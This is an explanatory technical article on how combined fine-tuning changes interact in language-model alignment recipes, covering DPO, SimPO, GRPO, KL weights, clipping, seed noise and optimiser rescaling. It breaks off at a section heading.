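# Interaction effects when training changes are combined in alignment fine-tuning recipes

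## What it means for training changes to interact

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, respect human preferences about helpfulness and safety, or reason more reliably. A recipe is the full set of choices they make: the loss (the quantity that training minimises), how they handle the data, the optimiser that updates the model's weights, and settings such as the learning rate. A training change, or "trick", is one modification to the recipe that a developer can switch on or off. Two training changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

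Researchers usually propose such changes one at a time, but developers combine them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists seven changes to one published algorithm. Advice about individual changes also conflicts. In *Part I*, a study of reinforcement learning tricks, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite one method that divides rewards by their standard deviation and another that removes this step. They suspect that differences in settings, training data and starting models explain many of these disagreements.

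### The stages of a recipe

Recipes typically draw on supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 on tokens the model should learn to write and 0 elsewhere. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a recipe for research agents, the mask leaves out the instructions and the output of tools.

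Preference tuning works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), took a longer route: its developers trained a separate reward model to score answers, then ran reinforcement learning against those scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. That penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and its weight is $\beta$. The best possible model under this goal has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus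 a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to one prompt. What remains is a loss on the pair itself. Write $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how much more likely the model makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ than the reference does. Then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\big].$$

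Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the most weight in the gradient.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training raises or lowers their probability according to a reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximises

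$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t)\big].$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better an outcome was than a baseline expectation. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_t$ is $\rho_t$ limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range. For InstructGPT, the developers added a KL penalty at every token.

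Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards. It samples $G$ answers to each prompt and scores each against the group, so that answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ has advantage $\hat A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R))/\text{std}(R)$. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta K_{i,t}\big)\Big],$$

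where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that answer, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage, and $K_{i,t}$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference at that token. The KL penalty sits in the loss, whereas PPO recipes for language models usually subtract it from the reward before computing advantages.

Five of the seven changes in *Olmo 3* alter this formula. They remove the KL penalty, average the loss over all tokens in the batch, raise the upper clipping limit, correct for mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, and stop dividing by the standard deviation. Of the other two, one discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and the other refills the batch with groups whose rewards differ. *DeepSeekMath* also gives SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO a common form,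 in which each method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. Changes that alter the same coefficient can clearly affect each other.

### Main effects and interaction contrasts

Take two changes, A and B, and four training runs. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.50 |
| A alone | 70% | 0.30 |
| B alone | 70% | 0.30 |
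| A and B | 82% | 0.18 |

Without B, change A adds 20 points. With B already in the recipe it adds 12. The main effect of A is the average over the combinations in the experiment, here 16 points, a figure that matches neither of the gains a developer would actually see. The interaction contrast is the score with both changes, minus A alone, minus B alone, plus the baseline:

$$82 - 70 - 70 + 50 = -8.$$

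This equals the 12-point gain minus the 20-point gain, and starting from B gives the same result. If the gains had added up, the combined run would have reached 90%.

The term "interaction contrast" comes from statistics; *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) uses it for risks of disease. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026), a study of five changes to small language models, follows a convention that halves the contrast, so a value of 0.012 there means that switching on one change alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024. A contrast doesn't explain why two changes interact. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines interaction as a kind of non-additivity and warns that the word need not imply any underlying synergism or antagonism.

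The invented table shows partial overlap. Both changes still help, but A already provides some of B's benefit. *Humains-Junior* (2025) has a clear example of the opposite case, mutual reinforcement, although one of its two factors is a prompt and not a training change. A small model scored 55.0% on 500 factual questions. Fine-tuning alone did not change the score, a structured prompt alone raised it to 58.5%, and the two together raised it to 72.7%. The contrast is +14.2 points. Treating the four scores as independent samples of 500 questions gives a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the contrast. That error does not include variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

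The effect of a change can also reverse direction when it is combined with another change. *Mixture of Training* (2026) describes a way to build a larger language model by training its parts separately and recombining them. The parts can train on the same batches of text or on different ones, with or without a small extra component called an aligner. In a model split into two parts, using different batches worsened perplexity (lower is better) from 38.9 to 50.4 without the aligner but improved it from 20.3 to 19.3 with the aligner. The same reversal appeared with four parts (478.2 to 584.0 without the aligner, 28.5 to 24.8 with it), which makes a chance result less likely. A developer who tested different batches only on the baseline without the aligner would have rejected a change that improves the full recipe.

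Identifying a reversal requires looking at the two separate effects, because the sign of the contrast is not enough. Here the two-part contrast is −12.5, which on a lower-is-better measure looks like ordinary reinforcement.

### The choice of measuring scale

The same four runs can show an interaction on one scale and none on another. In the invented table, change A multiplies the error rate by 0.6 both without B (from 0.5 to 0.3) and with B (from 0.3 to 0.18). The contrast is therefore exactly zero on a logarithmic scale of error, but it is −8 points in accuracy and about −0.18 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers.

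Whenever two changes each cut the error rate, their effects cannot be additive in both the error rate and its logarithm. Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem in factors that raise risk. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two such factors have additive effects, their joint effect must be less than the product of their separate effects. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. A multiplicative model predicts 221.3 and an additive one 30.9. The observed figure is significantly below the first but not significantly above the second, so the same data show a strong negative interaction on the multiplicative scale and no significant interaction on the additive scale. A simulation in *Linear Model and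 Extensions* (2024) generates an outcome whose logarithm is additive in two variables. A regression on the raw outcome gives a significant interaction, which disappears after taking logs.

Fine-tuning and pretraining studies report accuracy, loss and perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss per token. If two changes each reduce the loss by 0.1, and together reduce it by 0.2, they have no interaction in loss but a small one in perplexity. The choice of scale matters more for rare failures. Suppose two safety changes each halve a 2% rate of harmful answers, and together bring it to 0.5%. The second change then lowers the rate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point when used alone. But it still halves the rate, and a developer deciding whether to keep it would probably care more about that.

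Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable when some transformation of the scale eliminates it, and they advise against transforming to a scale that nobody can interpret. A reversal is never removable, because no order-preserving transformation turns a harm into a benefit. This is why the batch-sharing result still holds in log perplexity. For changes that merely overlap, the claim that "the gains do not add up" is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

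### Noise in an interaction contrast

Repeating a run with a new random seed, which sets things like the order of the data, changes its score. If scores vary independently across runs with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has variance $2s^2$, because variances add even when scores are subtracted. Its standard error is therefore about $1.41s$. An interaction contrast combines four runs, so its variance is $4s^2$ and its standard error is $2s$. The main effect estimated from the same four runs is the average of two differences, so its standard error is $s$.

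Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation across seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a simple difference as large as $s$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 16 seeds in each of two arms, or 32 runs. An interaction contrast of the same size needs about 32 seeds in each of four arms, or 128 runs. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, and detecting one half as large as $s$ takes about 500 runs.

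Few fine-tuning studies come near those numbers. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested two extra loss terms on a model that answers questions about images. Plain SFT scored 51.3%. Adding the contrastive term gave 51.8%, adding the ranking term gave 52.7%, and adding both gave 51.5%. Taken at face value, the ranking term gains 1.4 points without the contrastive term and loses 0.3 with it, which would be a reversal. The difference between those two effects, the interaction contrast, is −1.7 points. But each score comes from a single seed, and the version with both terms varied by 0.5 points between seeds. If that is a standard deviation and holds for all four versions, the contrast has a standard error of 1 point from seed variation alone. The paper concludes that neither term adds anything measurable to SFT, and these scores are not enough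 to establish an interaction either.

Adding test questions does not make up for having too few training runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting many observations from one run as independent repetitions, and ten thousand questions put to one trained model are all observations from one training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when only the seed changed, variation between its fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. Using too few questions also makes results unreliable. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, an account of reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

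Sharing seeds across the four runs can reduce noise in the contrast. If the runs use the same data in the same order, and a lucky order raises all four scores equally, the increase cancels out. Sengupta fed identical batches to all configurations with the same seed. How much noise this removes depends on how strongly the runs' scores are correlated, which is hard to estimate from two or three seeds.

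### Fixed and retuned settings

Researchers can hold the learning rate, $\beta$ and other settings constant across all four runs, or tune them separately for each run. Holding them constant shows whether the two changes interact at those particular values. Tuning each run separately shows the best score each combination can reach, and therefore whether a developer who is willing to tune gains anything from using both changes.

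An interaction measured at a fixed learning rate can disappear entirely when the learning rate is retuned for each run. Suppose a score depends only on the size of the training step, and is 60 at the best size and 56 at half or double that size. The baseline uses half the best step size, and changes A and B each double the step. Either change alone raises the score from 56 to 60, but together they make the step twice the best size, and the score falls back to 56. The interaction contrast is −8, because each change adds 4 points alone but subtracts 4 when added to the other. If the learning rate is retuned in all four runs, every run reaches 60, and both the interaction and the benefits of A and B disappear, because A and B helped only by correcting a badly chosen learning rate.

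Good settings change when other parts of a recipe change. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its model needed significantly higher learning rates in SFT and DPO than an earlier recipe for a different base model, Llama 3.1. Which of two changes looks better can also depend on their settings. Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each. Clipping scored 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, ahead of the best KL penalty at 0.74, but at $\epsilon = 0.3$ it scored 0.70 and fell behind several of the penalties. Retuning one setting in isolation doesn't always work either. In *Lecture 4*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert points out that PPO's clipping ties the batch size to the effective step size, so a new learning rate cannot simply make up for a new batch size.

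Retuning each combination takes extra runs and can also bias the comparison. The best of several noisy scores is biased upwards, and more so for a combination that received more attempts, so a fair comparison needs an equal search for each. Many studies retune only partly. Sengupta chose one peak learning rate for each of two optimisers and did not tune the architectures separately. In that experiment, switching the optimiser therefore also switches to a learning rate chosen for it, while changing the architecture leaves the learning rate as it was.

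## Why separate terms in a loss function affect each other

Many recipes write the loss as a sum, such as a preference term plus an SFT term, or a reward term minus a KL penalty. All the terms act on the same parameters (the model's weights), and a test score depends on the final values of those parameters. The effect of one term on the score can therefore depend on the other terms, even though the terms are simply added or subtracted in the loss.

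One parameter is enough to show this. Suppose that baseline training leaves a parameter $\theta$ at 0 and that test error is the squared distance from its best value, 1. Changes A and B each raise $\theta$ by 0.8.

| Run | $\theta$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 |
| A alone | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| B alone | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 0.36 |

Either change alone cuts the error from 1 to 0.04, a 96% reduction. Together they overshoot the target and leave an error of 0.36, nine times as large as with one change. The interaction contrast is $0.36 - 0.04 - 0.04 + 1 = 1.28$. Because lower error is better, a positive contrast means that the combination reduces the error by less than the sum of the separate gains. That sum would put the error at −0.92, which is impossible for a squared distance. Neither change is faulty, and the two together would land exactly on the target if a developer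 weakened both pushes to 0.5.

### The cross-term in a quadratic loss

With many parameters, $\theta$ becomes a vector, and near its best value $\theta^*$ the test error is approximately quadratic:

$$E(\theta) = E^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the error. Its entry $H_{jk}$ measures how much the slope along parameter $j$ changes when parameter $k$ moves. If change A moves the parameters by a vector $a$, change B moves them by $b$, and both together move them by $a+b$, then almost everything cancels in the interaction contrast. What remains is the cross-term

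$$a^\top H\, b = \sum_{j,k} a_j H_{jk} b_k.$$

In the one-parameter example, $H = 2$, so the cross-term is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.28$, as before. The size of the interaction does not depend on the best value $\theta^*$, though $\theta^*$ still determines whether the combination beats either change alone.

The cross-term is zero when one change moves the parameters only in directions where the error is flat, or when the two changes move different groups of parameters and $H$ has no entries linking the groups. Without that second condition on $H$, changes to different parameters can still interact. For example, if the error is $(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$, A raises $\theta_1$ by 0.8 and B raises $\theta_2$ by 0.8, then the errors with neither change, A alone, B alone and both are again 1, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. The cross-term can also be negative, for instance when one change corrects a side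 effect of the other, and the two together then reduce the error by more than the sum of their separate reductions.

All this assumes that the movements add, which is true if each new term applies a constant push to a quadratic training loss. They don't add if each term instead pulls towards a preferred value. Let the baseline loss be $\theta^2/2$, and let A and B each add $2(\theta-1)^2$. Minimising the loss with either term gives $\theta = 0.8$. Using both gives 0.89 rather than 1.6, because each term pulls less as the other brings the parameter closer to 1. The error is then about 0.01, the lowest of the four runs, but the contrast is still +0.93. Two changes with identical separate results can therefore overshoot in one recipe and only overlap in another, depending on the form of the terms.

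This algebra is a reason to expect some interaction by default, but it does not show how large the interaction will be in a real recipe. Few developers could compute the relevant parts of $H$ for a model with billions of parameters, and fine-tuning may move the model too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. For particular pairs of changes, however, the loss formulas show how one change alters the strength of the other.

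### Advantage scaling and the effective KL weight

Let $s$ now stand for the standard deviation by which GRPO divides each advantage, which measures the spread between answers to one prompt and not between seeds. Leaving clipping aside, the objective for one prompt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\text{mean}(R)}{s} - \beta\,\text{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\text{mean}(R) - \beta s\,\text{KL}\Big).$$

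Dividing the advantage by $s$ has the same effect on the best policy for a given prompt as multiplying the KL weight $\beta$ by $s$, because neither the constant group mean nor the overall factor of $1/s$ changes which policy maximizes the objective. A developer who sets $\beta$ therefore gets an effective weight of $\beta s$.

For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

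| Success rate | $s$ | Effective KL weight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | $0.5\beta$ | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | $0.3\beta$ | +0.33 | −3.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | $0.1\beta$ | +0.10 | −9.9 |

Success rates of 10% and 1% give the same values of $s$ as 90% and 99%, respectively. So the penalty is relatively weakest on prompts the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, and its relative strength on a given prompt falls as the success rate rises from 50% towards 100%.

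Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how this affects the best policy in each round of training. That policy's log-odds of success equal the reference model's plus $1/(\beta s)$, with $s$ taken from the previous round. At $\beta = 1$, the increase is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 10 for one at 99%, while an undivided advantage would give 1 in both cases. The derivation omits clipping and assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, so real runs will not reproduce these figures. But the relative size of the reward and KL gradients on an unclipped token follows directly from the objective.

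If a developer tunes $\beta$ with the division in place and then removes the division, the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward on a prompt at 50%, and ten times as strong on one at 99%. No single new $\beta$ restores the old balance, because $s$ differs between prompts. Liu and colleagues examined a variant that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That number is the same for every prompt in the batch, so a new $\beta$ can compensate within any one batch. If $\beta$ is zero, as in *Olmo 3*, this interaction cannot arise.

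Even without a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation $s$ of a prompt's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. For 0/1 rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that a prompt's update is the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong answers, multiplied by $s$ with the division and by $s^2$ without it. If that difference is the same for two prompts, one that the model answers correctly 99% of the time gets a fifth of the weight of one it answers correctly 50% of the time with the division, and one twenty-fifth without it.

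The same algebra applies to the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that when a recipe multiplies rewards by $a$ and gives the KL penalty a weight $\lambda$, only the ratio $\lambda/a$ matters. Some recipes score answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026), which doubles the rewards' standard deviation $s$. Switching from 0/1 to ±1 rewards therefore halves the relative weight of the penalty, unless the recipe divides advantages by $s$, in which case the switch has no effect. A test of reward coding could then show an effect in one recipe and none in another, even if the two differ only in how they scale advantages.

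The interaction also depends on where the penalty is applied. GRPO keeps it in the loss. If a recipe instead subtracts it from the reward before standardising, the division scales reward and penalty together and their ratio stays at $\beta$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the resulting gradient is not the sum of separate reward and KL gradients, because the division multiplies the penalty by roughly $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its strength now depends on the success rate $p$. According to *ARES* (2025), subtracting the penalty from the reward also adds variance to the advantages, which a separate KL term in the loss avoids. Two papers could therefore both report on "a KL penalty with standardised advantages" but describe different interactions.

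Clipping and filtering also affect the balance between the reward and KL terms. When clipping removes the reward gradient on a token, the gradient of a KL term in the loss remains. Clipping limits the probability ratio but not the advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that a single correct answer among 16 still has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in a group that is half right. Filtering out groups with identical rewards removes the KL gradient on those prompts but no reward gradient, because every advantage in such a group is already zero.

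Evidence from trained models supports parts of this account. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies how dividing the advantage by the standard deviation interacts with a bonus for diverse answers, rather than with a KL penalty. A numerical calculation predicted that the division would shift the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and models with 9 billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the prediction at group sizes of four and eight. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, combined a strong KL penalty with a divided advantage and found that learning was about as fast with both as with neither. An effective weight of $\beta s$ could explain why the penalty did less harm there, but the paper does not test that mechanism.

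There is also some evidence that the KL weight should vary with reward. For models that locate items on a screen, *GuirlVG* (2025) multiplied $\beta$ by the reward as a fraction of its maximum, which gained 1.8% over the best fixed $\beta$. This scaling strengthens the penalty as answers improve, whereas dividing by $s$ weakens it once the success rate passes 50%. The result comes from one task and does not isolate the division, so it is a reason to test the pair but does not show how the pair would perform.

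### Length normalisation and beta

The quantity inside DPO's logistic function, its logit, is $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$, where $h$ compares the model with the reference and is a sum over all tokens of an answer. Length normalisation replaces each sum with an average per token, so the logit becomes

$$\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{n_w}-\frac{h(y_l)}{n_l}\right],$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. If both have $n$ tokens, the logit is $n$ times smaller than before. Leaving $\beta$ unchanged amounts to running ordinary DPO with $\beta/n$.

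The difference is large at realistic lengths. For two answers of 200 tokens with $h(y_w) = 20$, $h(y_l) = -20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary logit is 4. The pair gets a weight of 0.018 in the gradient because the model already separates the answers well. After normalisation, the logit is 0.02 and the weight is 0.495, almost the same as for a pair the model does not separate at all, so training continues as if the model had not learned this pair. Raising $\beta$ to 20 restores the original loss exactly, as long as all answers have 200 tokens.

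Because real answers differ in length, no value of $\beta$ makes the two losses equal. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and $h(y_w) = 20$, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and $h(y_l) = 10$. The ordinary difference is +10, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the normalised difference is $0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$, so it counts as wrongly ranked. Length normalisation therefore changes which pairs need correcting as well as the scale of the differences, and retuning $\beta$ can undo only the change of scale. A comparison at a fixed $\beta$ measures both effects together.

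*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) took variants of DPO apart and recombined their components. The best $\beta$ was 0.01 for ordinary DPO and 10 with length normalisation added. The direction of this change agrees with the algebra, and a thousandfold increase is the right order of magnitude for answers of several hundred tokens. This is not a controlled test of the scaling rule, because the learning rate also rose, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. But it shows how misleading an ablation could be if it added length normalisation and kept everything else fixed.

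### SimPO's margin as a reference policy

SimPO is a preference-tuning method that drops DPO's reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use average log-probabilities and subtract a constant margin $\gamma$, which gives the logit

$$\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{n_w}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{n_l}\right]-\gamma.$$

The margin sets how far the preferred answer has to be ahead of the rejected one before the pair loses most of its weight in training. The motivation for using a margin comes from classifiers, where a larger margin between classes often improves performance on new examples.

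DPO has no visible margin, so adding one looks like a separate improvement. But rearranging the length-normalised DPO logit gives the same first part, with the reference model contributing a margin of its own:

$$M = \beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{n_w}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{n_l}\right].$$

The margin set by the reference model stays fixed throughout training but differs between pairs. With $\beta = 2.5$, if the reference gives the preferred answer an average log-probability of −1.0 and the rejected one −1.3, the margin is 0.75. A second pair with averages of −1.2 and −1.0 has a margin of −0.5, so the trained model can satisfy the loss while still assigning the rejected answer a somewhat higher probability. SimPO with $\gamma = 1$ would give both pairs a margin of 1. Adding the same $\gamma$ to DPO would give them margins of 1.75 and 0.5. In DPO, the constant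 partly repeats a requirement that the reference model already imposes.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao et al.) rewrites SimPO's margin as a reference policy $\pi_\gamma$, under which the average log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by $\gamma/\beta$ in every pair. This makes $M$ equal to $\gamma$, so SimPO is length-normalised DPO with $\pi_\gamma$ as the reference. (The paper writes the constant as $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma/\beta$, but the identity with SimPO's loss needs the division by $\beta$.) Such a policy always exists if each prompt has only one pair, but it cannot exist if the preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A.

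Once DPO and SimPO both have a reference, they can be mixed. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)\gamma$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives length-normalised DPO and $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO. They describe this as DPO with a reference proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_\gamma^{1-\alpha}$. That description is exact when the two answers have equal length, but approximate otherwise, because the constant that makes the mixed probabilities sum to one does not cancel.

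The rewriting is algebra, but using it to explain test scores is an interpretation. That interpretation is consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that raising $\gamma$ steadily lowered DPO's scores and that an intermediate $\alpha$ scored higher than either extreme, but other explanations are possible. Meng and colleagues found that too large a margin also hurts SimPO, which has no reference model for the margin to duplicate, and a mixture has an advantage over either pure method because it has an extra setting to tune. The algebra does establish that adding a margin and removing the reference model are not independent changes, because removing the reference model also removes a margin.

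### Averaging over answers or over tokens

GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so every answer in a group of $G$ has weight $1/G$. Averaging over all tokens instead gives an answer of $n_i$ tokens a weight of $n_i/\sum_j n_j$. In a group with three answers of 100 tokens and one of 1,700, each answer has 25% of the weight under GRPO's method, but averaging over all tokens gives the long answer 85% and each short one 5%.

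A filter that masks answers longer than 1,000 tokens removes a quarter of the weight in the first recipe and 85% in the second. If the denominator stays the same, the remaining gradient shrinks accordingly, which resembles a lower learning rate for that batch. If the recipe divides by the remaining weight instead, each short answer's contribution grows by a factor of 1.33 in the first recipe and 6.67 in the second. The same filter therefore changes training much more when the recipe averages over tokens.

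Averaging also affects how the advantages balance. Suppose the three short answers are correct and the long one is wrong. Their standardised advantages are +0.58 each and −1.73, which sum to zero with equal weights. With token weights the sum is −1.39, and the update mainly lowers the long answer's probability. The filter would remove this answer. If the recipe computes advantages before filtering, the three correct answers keep their positive advantages and the update only raises their probabilities. If it computes them after filtering, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

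Calculating these weights does not show how they affect benchmark results. Liu and colleagues found that the better form of averaging depended on the starting model and that the value of length filtering depended on the length limit. This is consistent with such interactions, but they evaluated the two changes separately. The effects can also be too small to detect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a short experiment on a model with a billion parameters, in which changing the normalisation changed accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.003 on one seed and 0.018 on another, about as much as the seeds differed from each other. The experiment ran for only 80 training steps, so it does not show what would happen in a longer run.

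### Feedback through generated data

The interactions described so far appear within a single gradient step. Reinforcement learning adds one that develops over many steps, because the model generates the answers it later trains on. A change that alters the model's behaviour early in training therefore also alters the data for every other part of the recipe.

Clipping is the best-studied example. It affects entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the upper and lower clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. To isolate the effect of clipping, they considered random rewards, which carry no information about the answers and, without clipping, leave entropy unchanged to first order. The upper limit stops training from further raising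 token probabilities that have already risen a lot. These tend to belong to tokens the model rarely produces, so blocking their growth lowers entropy. The lower limit stops training from further reducing probabilities that have already fallen a lot, which protects rare tokens and raises entropy.

The direction of both effects depends on pretrained models concentrating most of their probability on a few tokens, and may differ for other distributions. The proofs also use simplified updates rather than AdamW, the optimiser that GRPO runs typically use. When Park and colleagues trained models on mathematical problems with real rewards, they could still raise or lower entropy by adjusting the two clipping limits.

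Entropy in turn affects other parts of a recipe. If a model's answers become nearly identical, more groups will have identical rewards. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. With eight answers per prompt ($G=8$), this is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. A looser upper clipping limit could therefore, hundreds of steps later, change how many groups a filter discards and which values of $s$ divide the advantages, even though neither calculation includes the clipping limit. This is a conjecture that combines the tested effect on entropy with the group probabilities above.

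Whether a reward affects a behaviour depends on how often the model tries that behaviour, so any change that affects exploration can alter the reward's effect. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on text puzzles in which the right move was sometimes to switch tools after two failures. When the training text showed that switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, and training made the switch rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

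Clipping matters more when a recipe reuses data, and the best clipping range depends on how long the data is reused. Developers often make several updates from one batch of generated answers, and with each update the model drifts further from the version that wrote them. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), Tian, Xie and Wei made as many as 1,024 updates per batch, where about four is common. Clipping at the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 then removed the gradient from a growing share of tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first but later collapsed.

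To find the cause of the collapse, Tian and colleagues marked the points in low-scoring answers where a token had become extremely improbable under the current model. Masking only those tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the text that followed them did. Loose clipping was usable only with this third change, so an ablation that tested loose clipping alone would have led researchers to reject it.

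### Rescaling by the optimiser

Whether a change to the loss does anything can also depend on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so doubling the loss doubles the step. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and AdamW instead keep running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and move the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

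where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, and the factor cancels, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

Adam cancels a change in the scale of the whole loss, but not a change in the relative weight of its terms. Suppose every prompt in a batch has $s = 0.1$. Dividing the advantages by $s$ makes the reward gradient ten times as large and leaves the KL gradient unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying the whole objective by 10 and the KL weight by 0.1. Plain gradient descent then takes a step ten times as long, with a relatively weaker KL penalty. Adam cancels the factor of 10, so only the weaker penalty remains. If there is no KL penalty, Adam cancels the entire change. When $s$ differs between prompts, the division also changes the prompts' relative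 weights, and no optimiser cancels that change.

Length normalisation can also change the balance between loss terms. At the start of preference tuning, the model equals the reference, so every DPO logit is zero. For answers of $n$ tokens, normalising without changing $\beta$ then makes the preference gradient $n$ times smaller. If the preference term is the only one in the loss, Adam restores the size of the first steps. If the loss also has an SFT term with a fixed weight, that term becomes $n$ times heavier relative to the preference term, and Adam does not correct this. A developer might then blame the SFT term itself for a result that comes from its new relative weight.

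The cancellation is exact only for a constant factor that applies from the first step. If the scale of the loss drifts during training, as it does when success rates rise and $s$ falls, the running averages take time to adjust. The average of squared gradients reflects roughly the last 20 steps at the decay rate of 0.95 that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used, and roughly the last 1,000 at the common default of 0.999. Many recipes also cap the overall size of the gradient before the optimiser uses it. Because the cap is fixed, rescaling the loss changes how often the gradient reaches it, so a factor that Adam would otherwise cancel can affect training.

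## Ablations that add or remove one change at a time

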